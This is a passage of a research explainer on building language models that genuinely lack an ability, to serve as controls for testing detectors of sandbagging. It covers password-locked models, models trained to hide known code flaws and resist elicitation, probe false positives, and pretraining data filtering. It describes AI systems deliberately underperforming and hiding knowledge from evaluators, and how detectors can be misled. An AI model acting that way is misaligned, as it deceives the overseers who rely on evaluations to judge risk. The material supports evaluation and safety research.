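# Building AI Models That Truly Lack an Ability, for Comparison with Models That Hide One

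## Why a test for hidden ability needs models that have none

An inability control is an AI model that researchers have built to lack a particular ability, so that they can compare it with models that have the ability and hide it. Before releasing a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers by predicting what comes next), a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. Developers take a low score as reassurance, but a model can score badly either because it cannot do the task or because its training, its instructions or its own choice holds it back. Anyone who proposes a method for telling these cases apart has to test it on both kinds of model.

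Suppose two models each score 25% on a test with four options per question. One knows nothing about the subject and guesses, while the other knows nearly all the answers but deliberately gives enough wrong ones to get the same score. A developer who sees only the scores will treat the models alike and badly misjudge one of them.

The developer could check whether the model scores well below chance, a method that forensic neuropsychologists use with people and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models. People who don't know the answers score at chance. Those who score well below it must know the right answers, since otherwise they could not avoid them so consistently. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing yields 25 right answers on average, and 17 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A model that gets only five right almost certainly knows the subject.

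However, a model can underperform deliberately without scoring below chance. When the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. A model that always picks option B scores about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly across the four positions, whatever it knows. The uneven choice of positions is itself a clue, but the same paper acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both a weak model's accuracy and its spread of answers. The developer could not then tell the two models apart by their answers alone, and would have to change something about the model or look inside it.

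### The terms

A model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that uses selected examples. It mostly shapes how the model answers, though it can also add knowledge.

A model's capability is what it can do when nothing holds it back, including after a stated amount of elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out an ability through better prompts, fine-tuning, or direct changes to the model's internal activity. A suppressed capability is one that is still in the weights but does not show under some or all conditions. Genuine inability means that the model does badly because its weights lack the knowledge or skill it needs, and that judgement is always relative to a stated elicitation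 effort.

Sandbagging is performing below one's capability on a test, either on purpose or because of training that imitates purpose. The second kind includes a model that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which other researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model is probably executing a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue more broadly that a deception detector needs test cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. Trained imitations partly solve this problem, because the people who built the model at least know what they trained it to do.

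The standard imitation is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a strong model on its own good answers to a set of questions and on poor answers from a much weaker model. Each training example used the good answer if the prompt contained the password and the poor answer if it didn't. In their coding experiment, a model with seven billion weights learned to write code like one with a billion unless the prompt contained the password.

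Here, a detector is any method for deciding whether a model is hiding an ability. One common type is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict some property, such as deception. A false positive occurs when a detector flags a model that is hiding nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses false positives to distinguish detection from elicitation. Elicitation succeeds if it restores full performance, whatever caused the shortfall, while a detector must catch hidden abilities without producing false positives.

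### Proving presence and proving absence

It is easy to prove that a password-locked model has an ability. The researcher supplies the password, and one clear rise in the score is enough. Taylor and colleagues, who ran a contest between builders and detectors of sandbagging models at the UK AI Security Institute, required a rise of at least ten percentage points on some test. The rise had to be statistically significant at 100 questions, and the password could not help with the task itself.

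A model's written reasoning can serve the same purpose. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find flaws in short pieces of code but not report the hard ones. They require what they call retention, meaning that the model must still show evidence of having the knowledge it withholds. Without that evidence, a low score might mean that training had destroyed the skill, in which case an elicitation method would fail because there was nothing to recover.

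No single result can prove that a model lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, and nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Even for a single prompt, repeated failure only limits how high the success rate could be. Suppose a model fails all 128 attempts at a task. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)^128, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/128. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore puts the upper limit at about 2.3%. A model with that success rate would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in another hundred attempts.

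Fine-tuning is a more thorough test than prompting, and there is a serious argument that failure under fine-tuning is evidence that a model lacks an ability. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives a chess example. Suppose developers train a suspect model on the moves of grandmasters. If it can imitate them, it will now play at their level, however it played before. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, its real strength before the training was probably below grandmaster level too. This is about the best evidence of absence available, and it comes from a safety research organisation that takes deliberate underperformance seriously.

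This method has weaknesses, some of which Redwood Research points out. It needs expert demonstrations, which nobody has for many tasks. A model might also be good at hacking using methods no human would use, and training it on examples of human hacking could then fail to bring out that ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of what a password-locked model could do. But when the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the locked models up to the level they reached with the password. Training on a weaker model's answers recovered only part of the hidden ability. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, the method did poorly on competition mathematics, because a model imitating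 a very weak mathematician hardly ever produced a success to reward. In each case the researchers knew the ability was there because they held the password. An outsider would have seen the model stay weak through fine-tuning and might well have concluded that it lacked the ability.

Finke and colleagues trained their model to resist elicitation. The original model found about 71% of the hard flaws. The trained one reported none, even through ten rounds of prompting by another model, but it named them in its private reasoning about as often as the original did. The prompting model had no access to that reasoning, and without it the trained model looks like one that can't find hard flaws.

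Taylor and colleagues had to forbid the honest models in their contest from scoring more than five points below the models they came from. They explain that no reliable technique exists for verifying that a model has lost a capability, so any larger drop might be hidden underperformance that the builders introduced by accident. The rule keeps the labels accurate, but it also excludes any model that became incapable through training, and such models are a large part of what a detector would be used on in practice.

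### Inability relative to effort

The absence of an ability is also hard to define, however carefully a model is tested, because enough training teaches a model almost anything. A model that has never seen organic chemistry will start to pass chemistry exams after fine-tuning on enough textbooks. If "unable" meant "would fail after any amount of effort", hardly any model would count as unable to do a given task, so the definition has to limit how much effort is allowed.

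Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define what a model can do relative to a budget. A language model gives almost every possible string of text some probability above zero, so asking what it could conceivably write rules out almost nothing. They ask instead which behaviours it can produce in practice under finite limits on sampling, on training, and on how far training may move it from its starting point. Some behaviours appear on an ordinary attempt, some only once in many attempts, and some only after a series of improbable steps.

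Their account also shows how the limits enter. Consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and compare a right answer a with a wrong answer b. Write p for their probabilities before training, q for their probabilities at the optimum of training, R for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Then

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β.

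If the correct answer starts out a million times less likely than the wrong one, the first term on the right-hand side is about −13.8 (in natural logarithms), and the correct answer becomes the more likely one once the reward gap divided by β exceeds 13.8. The same model therefore stays "unable" under a strong penalty and becomes "able" under a weak one. The formula describes an ideal optimum, but real training can reward the correct answer only after the model happens to produce it, as the mathematics experiment showed. The budget should therefore also include the number of attempts.

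METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposes in its elicitation guidelines that testers put in enough effort to reach whatever a plausible amount of later improvement could reach, since a thief or a determined user may do that work. It also warns that it is hard to put an upper bound on the gains from clever prompting and tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes elicitation as a procedure developers use to get such a bound. The bound holds only for that procedure, and someone with more examples or computing time can exceed it.

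The flaw-hiding model of Finke and colleagues reported about 3% of the hard flaws after 64 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary chat, and never more than 14% through 384 steps. At 512 steps it reported 40%. The original model did no better after 64 steps of the same training, because chat training wears down the skill itself. A tester who stopped at 384 steps could reasonably have concluded that the flaw-hiding model lacked the ability, and would have been wrong. A claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore state the methods, the number and quality of the examples, and the length of training that failed to produce it.

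More effort doesn't always make a test more informative, though. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can raise accuracy by bringing out an ability the model already has or by teaching it a new one, and that the usual measurements don't cleanly separate the two.

### Missing facts, missing skills, missing inclination

"Lacks the ability" can also mean quite different things. A model may lack the facts, or it may have the facts but lack the skill to use them, as when it knows the rules of a calculation but loses track partway through. Or it may have both but not be inclined to use them, so it refuses, gives up early, or holds back.

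METR's guidelines sort failures along roughly these lines. They count refusals on ethical grounds as "spurious" because a little fine-tuning removes them, and ignorance of general information such as today's date as spurious because a line in the prompt can fix it. They count lack of expertise in a technical field, and trouble with mental arithmetic that the task requires, as "real" limits. METR says these categories are informed guesses that it has not tested by experiment.

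Still, they suggest how to probe a failure. A model that lacked only facts should improve when the prompt supplies them. Greenblatt and colleagues use translation to illustrate the limit of this method. It is fair for a prompt to tell the model to act as a professional translator, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary provides the ability being tested. If the facts don't help, the model lacks skill or inclination, which are the hardest to tell apart from outside.

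An inability control must lack the facts or the skill a task requires, so a model that merely refuses does not qualify. Which of the two it lacks also matters, because a model without the facts may reason fluently to a wrong answer, while a model without the skill gives a muddled one. If the hiding model withholds facts and the control lacks skill, a detector can tell them apart by the quality of their prose.

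### What happens without such a control

In this invented example, a detector flags 95% of models that hide an ability, 2% of models that are capable and honest, and 40% of models that are truly incapable. Five percent of audited models hide an ability.

The 40% is high because hiding models and incapable models both give wrong answers, while capable honest models mostly give right ones. If the detector's developers compared hiding models only with capable honest ones, they may have built a detector of wrong answers without noticing.

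Suppose an auditor runs the detector on 2,000 models, 100 of which are hiding an ability, and it flags 95 of those 100. If the other 1,900 are capable and honest, it also flags 38 of them, so 95 of the 133 flags are correct, or 71%, which an auditor could use. If the other 1,900 are incapable, it flags 760 of them, so 95 of the 855 flags are correct, or 11%. Even if only a tenth of the 1,900 are incapable and the rest are capable and honest, only about 46% of the flags are correct.

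Auditors need a detector for hidden ability when a model scores low on a test of dangerous skills, not when it scores 90%. Among low scorers, the honest models are mostly the ones that can't do the task. A published false-positive rate that comes only from capable models therefore describes models that an auditor will rarely need to check.

### What a control must match

So the control has to lack the ability. It also has to resemble the hiding model in every other respect that a detector might pick up, or the detector will pass its test by picking up one of those differences instead.

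A control model should first match the sandbagging model's test score, which is easy to get wrong. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, fine-tuned small models to fail school mathematics problems when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. In the first version, the marker lowered accuracy from about 53% to under 2%. They then ran one of their detectors, which compares a model's answers with and without the marker, on several models that were not sandbagging. A smaller model scored about 35% on the problems and a less trained one about 65%, both far above the sandbagging model's score with the marker. The only control with a matching score was made by accident, when an attempt to train a model to hide the ability destroyed it instead. That model scored 1.5% with or without the marker. It also came closest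 to a false alarm, at 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 0.7 triggers a flag, while the less trained model scored 0.51 and the smaller one 0.38.

The comparison model's size matters because a small model differs from a large one in much more than the ability being tested. It is usually weaker at everything, so a detector that looks for uneven results across subjects can correctly judge that the small model isn't hiding an ability without having learned anything about hiding. Also, a probe built for a large model often cannot run on a small one, because it reads a list of activations whose length depends on the model's design.

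A probe can also mistake a change in output style for hidden ability. Soopal and colleagues built a harmless model that changed the format of its answers when the audit marker was present, with almost no effect on accuracy. Two of the four probes they tried on it flagged the reformatted answers. Those probes had detected a change in behaviour that depended on the marker, regardless of whether it hid anything. If a control writes shorter answers than the hiding model, or hedges less, a probe could likewise detect the difference in style rather than the hiding.

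The last thing to match is the amount of fine-tuning. Hiding models in these experiments are nearly always fine-tuned, and fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe that perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original it came from. But the probe also flagged 99% of examples from two models that had been similarly fine-tuned without sandbagging, because it had learned to recognise fine-tuning. Training the probe against a matched harmless model cut false positives to between 0 and 1.5%, but only for that pair. When they trained on four pairs from separate training runs and tested on a fifth, the probe met the standard they had set in advance in one of five cases. In the worst case, it flagged about 65% of the harmless model's examples.

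## Leaving the subject out of the training data

The most direct way to build a model that lacks some knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. Developers call this data filtering. They find and remove material on the unwanted subject from the pretraining text, then train a model on the rest. If they also train a second model of the same design on the full text, for equally long, the two models will differ in little except whether they had the chance to learn the subject. Creating this difference takes no fine-tuning, so a probe can't tell the models apart by the traces of fine-tuning that misled the probes of Soopal and colleagues.

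This method requires pretraining twice, which is expensive. The training data also contains hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to filter it with software, which makes mistakes. Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful content from their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it had worked. The paper supplies those details for a set of models that anyone can download.

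### Filtering whole documents

The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, avoided truly dangerous material. They aimed to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Its makers also published two collections of scientific papers: a forget set of 24,453 papers on subjects a model should forget, and a retain set of 66,360 on general biology, which it should keep.

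The first filter is a list of words. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the forget-set papers and then to check that each term, on its own, related to biological risk. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology, leaving 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training text without further checks. About 92% of the web documents were kept this way.

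The second filter is ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. For each document the word list catches, it estimates the probability that the document contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so they removed a document even if that probability was only about 1%. Building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

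They then combined the filters in different ways. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything that the word list catches. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, or roughly 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of pretraining. The weak filter treats the web documents in the same way, but in the final stage it keeps documents caught by the word list if the classifier labels them harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

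The strong filter removes a lot of harmless text. On held-out documents, the word list caught 98% of those it should have, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it caught needed removal, depending on the mix of documents. This is because the list includes terms that also appear in harmless biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). A developer worried about misuse may accept this, but it is a small defect in an inability control. The model will lack some ordinary biology as well as the target knowledge, and a detector could respond to the missing ordinary biology instead.

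O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier open model. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then 50 billion of higher-quality text with a larger share of science. Filtering left less text available, so they repeated a little of it to reach the same 550 billion tokens. In the weakly filtered version, they also filled the gap in the final stage with documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The models therefore differ in more than the missing subject, but they are much more alike than a large model and a small one would be. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the project's pretraining.

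### Measuring what the filtered models know

An ordinary multiple-choice score is a poor measure of what the filter removed, because anyone who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio will score 46%. The unfiltered model, which had read all the biology in the training text, was trained only until it reached 50% on the same public test. A filtered model could score in the forties by picking long answers without knowing the biology, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

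They dealt with this by making two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions and removed every question that the models could still get right, which left 868. In the second, which they call the cloze version, the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it excludes those that make no sense without the full list, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option.

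| Training text | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives a score of about 25% on both versions of the biology test. On the cloze version, the strongly filtered model shows no detectable knowledge, and the weakly filtered model shows almost none. On the multiple-choice version, both models still score 9 or 10 points above chance, which is at least half of the unfiltered model's 18-point margin. Whether the filtered models appear to lack the knowledge therefore depends on which version is used.

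The cloze result is probably the better guide. Removing the questions that three particular models could guess doesn't remove every shortcut, and a model that sees all four options can rule some out on general grounds. Another experiment supports this. The researchers added small disturbances to the models' internal activations, tuned on 32 sample questions to produce correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but failed on the cloze test, and they suspect the disturbances had brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Some of the surplus may still be real knowledge that a cloze test is too hard to bring out in a model this weak. The gap between the two filters means little, because with 868 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three points either way.

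These leftovers matter when testing a detector with such models. A truly ignorant model scores about 35% on this multiple-choice test, not 25%, so a model that hides its knowledge by scoring exactly 25% would look less like an ignorant model than its builders intended.

Prompting did little to improve the filtered models' answers, especially on the cloze version. The researchers put 16 solved examples before each question and, in a separate attack, searched by computer for a string of characters that would push a model toward correct answers.

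### Fine-tuning the filtered models

In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing subject. They used the forget-set papers, the source of the WMDP-Bio questions, and trained for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up, and they chose it because earlier work had found it the most resistant of its kind. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken model.

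Fine-tuning all the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no particular connection to the test, quickly made circuit breaking stop working but did not change the filtered models' scores.

This second experiment is arguably more informative because general articles can't teach a model much specialised virology, whereas the forget-set papers can teach it the missing material. If a model's score rises after training on general articles, the knowledge must have been in its weights already. The circuit-broken model had a suppressed capability, while the filtered models gave no sign of one.

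Fine-tuning on the scientific papers raised scores more than fine-tuning on an equal amount of text that the filter had removed. The researchers made this comparison to check whether the papers were weak material for their attack, using the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had rated most suspicious.

Stephen Casper, who led the work with Kyle O'Brien, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is a stronger claim than the paper makes. In the paper, the researchers concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms, and that anybody equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's real obstacle would be finding good training material, given that WMDP cost over $200,000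 to make. A researcher who uses these models as controls should claim only that they lack the knowledge relative to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Like *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's study by Chen and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to find whole documents with unwanted content. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite the two studies together as showing that good document filters robustly suppress abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

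### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford think the document is the wrong unit to filter. Unwanted knowledge often sits in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless page, as when an article on growing vegetables without soil mentions which germs contaminate salad. A document filter must either keep that passage or remove the whole article. Models can learn a good deal from such short passages. The standard example comes from Radford's earlier work on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases quoted in its English training documents.

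Their method therefore classifies each token separately. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, rather than remove a dangerous ability, because models of the size they could train are too weak to show one. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling an entire pretraining collection this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like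 "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing depending on the context.

Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, developers can use loss masking or removal to keep a model from learning them. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from those before it, and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to its error. Loss masking skips that adjustment for medical tokens. These tokens stay in the input, so the sentence remains coherent and the model can use them to predict the ordinary words that follow, but it may gradually learn something about what they mean. Removal also skips the adjustment, and it replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the sentences it trains on.

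Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With the 521-million-weight models, they varied the strictness of both kinds of filter, removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When the two filters reduced a model's medical knowledge equally, the token filter did less damage to its knowledge of biology.

They express the strength of a filter as a slowdown in computing. Suppose that a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C, predicts medical text with an average error L. An unfiltered model could reach the same error with some smaller amount, C₀(L). The slowdown is then

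slowdown = C / C₀(L).

For the largest models, document filtering lowered performance at predicting medical text to about that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. Token removal lowered it to about that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

The 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study. Training a model by the usual recipe takes computation in proportion to the square of its size, so the smallest model would have used roughly 1/900 of the computation of the largest, and a slowdown of 7,000 falls well outside that range. The difference between token and document filtering is very large either way, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

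This measure is also a ratio of prediction errors on text, and masking acts directly on those errors during training. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives masking an advantage on the measure, and they also tested the largest models on medical exams. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two sets of exam questions, one Indian and one American. At scores that low, the exams could hardly distinguish a slowdown of 30 from one of 7,000, because models with little medical knowledge and models with none both score close to chance.

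The models differed more clearly in their free-form answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded their replies to common health questions. It rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and about four times less relevant and coherent. Document filtering did less damage. Some of the filtered models' answers were fluent but false, such as the statement that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Others were circular, and one reply about bone cysts degenerated into repeating the word "bacteria".

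This is a problem for building controls, because a model that hides its medical knowledge will normally still write sensible sentences about medicine. The most thorough filter may therefore produce a worse control than a milder one, at least for any detector that relies on written answers.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. One had been treated with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce noise in place of its usual activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach that level, the model with masked tokens needed 3 times as many, and the model with removed tokens needed 13 times as many.

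A factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the factor of more than ten that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two studies differ in the size of their models, the unlearning method they compared against, and their measure of recovery, so their results don't strictly conflict. The strictness of the filters probably explains some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues removed a document on the slightest suspicion, while Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to balance misses against false alarms. The label "document-filtered" is therefore too vague for a control, because how ignorant the model is depends on how strict the filter was.

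### How the subject gets back in

Every filter misses some of the text it should remove. The 98% catch rate of O'Brien and colleagues' word list comes mainly from scientific papers like those that supplied the words, and the same knowledge can turn up on the web in lecture notes, news stories or exam questions that use plainer language. To prepare their classifier for such text, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. But the classifier only checks documents that the word list has already flagged, so it can clear harmless ones but can't find what the list missed.

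It is less clear how much a few missed documents matter. Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently might pick up an ability from a handful of mislabelled examples. They also found that, with enough pretraining compute, a poor classifier can still make a good filter if developers lower its threshold and accept losing more harmless text.

The near-chance scores of a small filtered model may not carry over to a large one trained on the same text, despite the finding that filtering works better at larger scale. That finding is based on the slowdown, which compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The slowdown grows with size because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones, but the filtered ones improve too. A filtered model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested could know more medicine than that model, even with a far greater slowdown.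 Larger models also needed fewer fine-tuning examples to catch up, as a share of their pretraining.

A model can also work out a fact that no document states. Suppose a filter removes every page that says which city is a certain country's capital. The training text may still contain railway timetables, reports of where parliament met, and embassy addresses, which a filter would have no good reason to remove. A capable enough model could combine them and name the capital. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of inference. Rathi and Radford cite their work when they explain the risk of loss masking, which leaves the forbidden words in the training text and lets a model infer something about them from the surrounding words.

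Models can infer missing facts from hints scattered across the training data. This is a harder problem than mislabelled text, since even a perfect classifier would not solve it. Each hint is harmless on its own, so a filter that judges documents or tokens one at a time would leave it in. The problem also gets worse as models get better at drawing inferences. For a control, the practical answer is to test the finished model for the missing facts, however strict the filter was.

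The last and simplest route is to put the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of forget-set papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer unaided and that a layperson would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, so filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read a passage and use it.

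A model trained without a subject can still improve when the prompt supplies the missing facts. This is a serious gap for developers who worry about misuse, because many AI systems can now search the web. It suits researchers who want a control, since a model that lacks only facts ought to improve in this way. A large improvement after an auditor adds reference material to the prompt therefore does not mean that the model was hiding anything.

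O'Brien and colleagues blocked this route by applying circuit breaking to the filtered models, which then failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Such a model lacks the knowledge and also has a suppressed ability to use it when supplied, so it makes a confusing control. An auditor who saw it fail an open-book question could reasonably suspect that it was holding back, and would be partly right. The combined defense still failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage containing the answer.

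### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents, such as a particular result in virology. A model that has read none of those documents has little chance of guessing the result. Filtering is less suited to skills such as reading closely or finding the flaw in an argument. People and models learn these from practice on almost any material, so a filter would have to remove most of the text to exclude all of that practice.

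In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion weights. Moonshot wanted to publish the weights without giving attackers a better tool than they already had. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

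The test was demanding. It used recently disclosed flaws in real software with the usual defences switched on, and the model had three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model scored almost 48 points higher with the hacking material removed, and would have scored 57 points higher with it. About five sixths of the improvement therefore came without the material that Moonshot had identified as relevant.

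Someone who can read a large program, follow how data moves through it and run experiments on it has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Moonshot deliberately kept the training that builds these programming skills. Maier reports that the company hadn't set out to make its models good at hacking, and that the ability grew along with general post-training, the training stages that follow pretraining.

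But this is not a clean test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and according to Maier, the company removed security material from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning. The model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. It also had the source code and a hint for each task, which made up for some missing facts. A model that had never read anything about computer security would surely do worse than 81%, but finding out how much worse would mean pretraining a model of this size from scratch.

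Either way, K3.1 Pro would be useless as an inability control for hacking, because both versions are very good at it. A researcher who wanted a model that couldn't hack would probably have to remove so much programming from the training data that the model would be bad at all software work. Any detector could then tell it from a capable model that was hiding its skill.

Inclinations are harder still to filter out. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and after safety training these models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested these models further and found that filtering did not consistently help against fine-tuning either. They suspect the difference is that a model needs exact information to answer a question about a laboratory technique, but can be rude, or willing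 to go along with a harmful request, without knowing anything in particular.

Rathi and Radford's explanation fits this. A model trained without medical text has rarely encountered medical words, so it can easily learn to treat them as unfamiliar. The words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences, so a model trained without toxic text has still encountered all of them and lacks only examples of the insulting use. If that is right, filtering out every discussion of sandbagging would probably not produce a model that never sandbags, since deliberately underperforming takes no special knowledge.

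Filtering can thus produce control models for tests of specialised facts, which include much of what developers ask about biology and chemistry. Researchers will need another method for hacking, or for long tasks that depend on planning and persistence.

### Using the released models as controls

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, most with copies saved partway through training. The collection includes the unfiltered model, several filtered ones, and an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which is useful for testing detectors. This last model has the knowledge but doesn't show it, as the WikiText experiment confirmed, while a filtered model of the same size and design lacks the knowledge. A method that claims to separate suppressed from missing knowledge should at least be able to tell these two models apart.

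Telling a filtered model from a circuit-broken one would be an easy test, because circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations and a probe could learn to recognise the scrambling. A model that sandbags presumably works out the right answer, or could, and then gives another one. To imitate that, a researcher would have to train the unfiltered model to hide its knowledge, perhaps behind a password, and then give the filtered model comparable fine-tuning without teaching it the missing answers.

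The researchers trained two of the released models, both strongly filtered, on invented documents with false biology. One set of documents has errors that would look plausible to a layperson, and the other has radical errors that extend to basic facts about cells. These models could reveal when a detector merely responds to wrong answers, since a model that has learned false facts can answer wrongly without hiding anything.

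The main drawback of the collection is that even the unfiltered model has rather little knowledge of the subject. It scores 36% on the cloze test against the strongly filtered model's 24%, a difference that would be on the edge of statistical significance with 100 questions. On multiple choice the gap is under 8 points, short of the ten-point rise that Taylor and colleagues required as proof of a hidden ability. A detector could fail on these models simply because the one hiding its knowledge has so little of it.

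Part of the problem is that the models, at 6.9 billion weights, are several hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their makers also stopped training them well short of what a 6.9-billion-weight model can achieve, and gave them no formal instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. A researcher can't count on such a model to underperform when told to, and can't interview it about what it knows. Many proposed detectors depend on one or the other.

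Researchers could do the instruction tuning themselves, but they would first have to remove the missing subject from the tuning examples, or the filtered model would begin to learn it. Fine-tuning may also introduce other differences between the models. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, after the same fine-tuning, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Two models that match closely after pretraining can therefore behave quite differently after identical fine-tuning, and a detector might react to those differences.

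## Using a smaller or less trained model

Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain a model twice, once with a subject in the training data and once without it. The cheapest control is an existing model that is too weak for the task. Anyone who follows the password-lock recipe of Greenblatt and colleagues already has one, because the locked model learns to imitate a weak model. In their coding experiment, the weak model was Pythia-1B and the strong model came from DeepSeek.

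### Choosing the weaker model

The obvious choice is a smaller model from the same family. Developers often release one design in several sizes, all trained on mostly the same text. Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, ranges from half a billion to 72 billion weights. The small model will resemble the large one in vocabulary and style, but it will be weaker at nearly everything.

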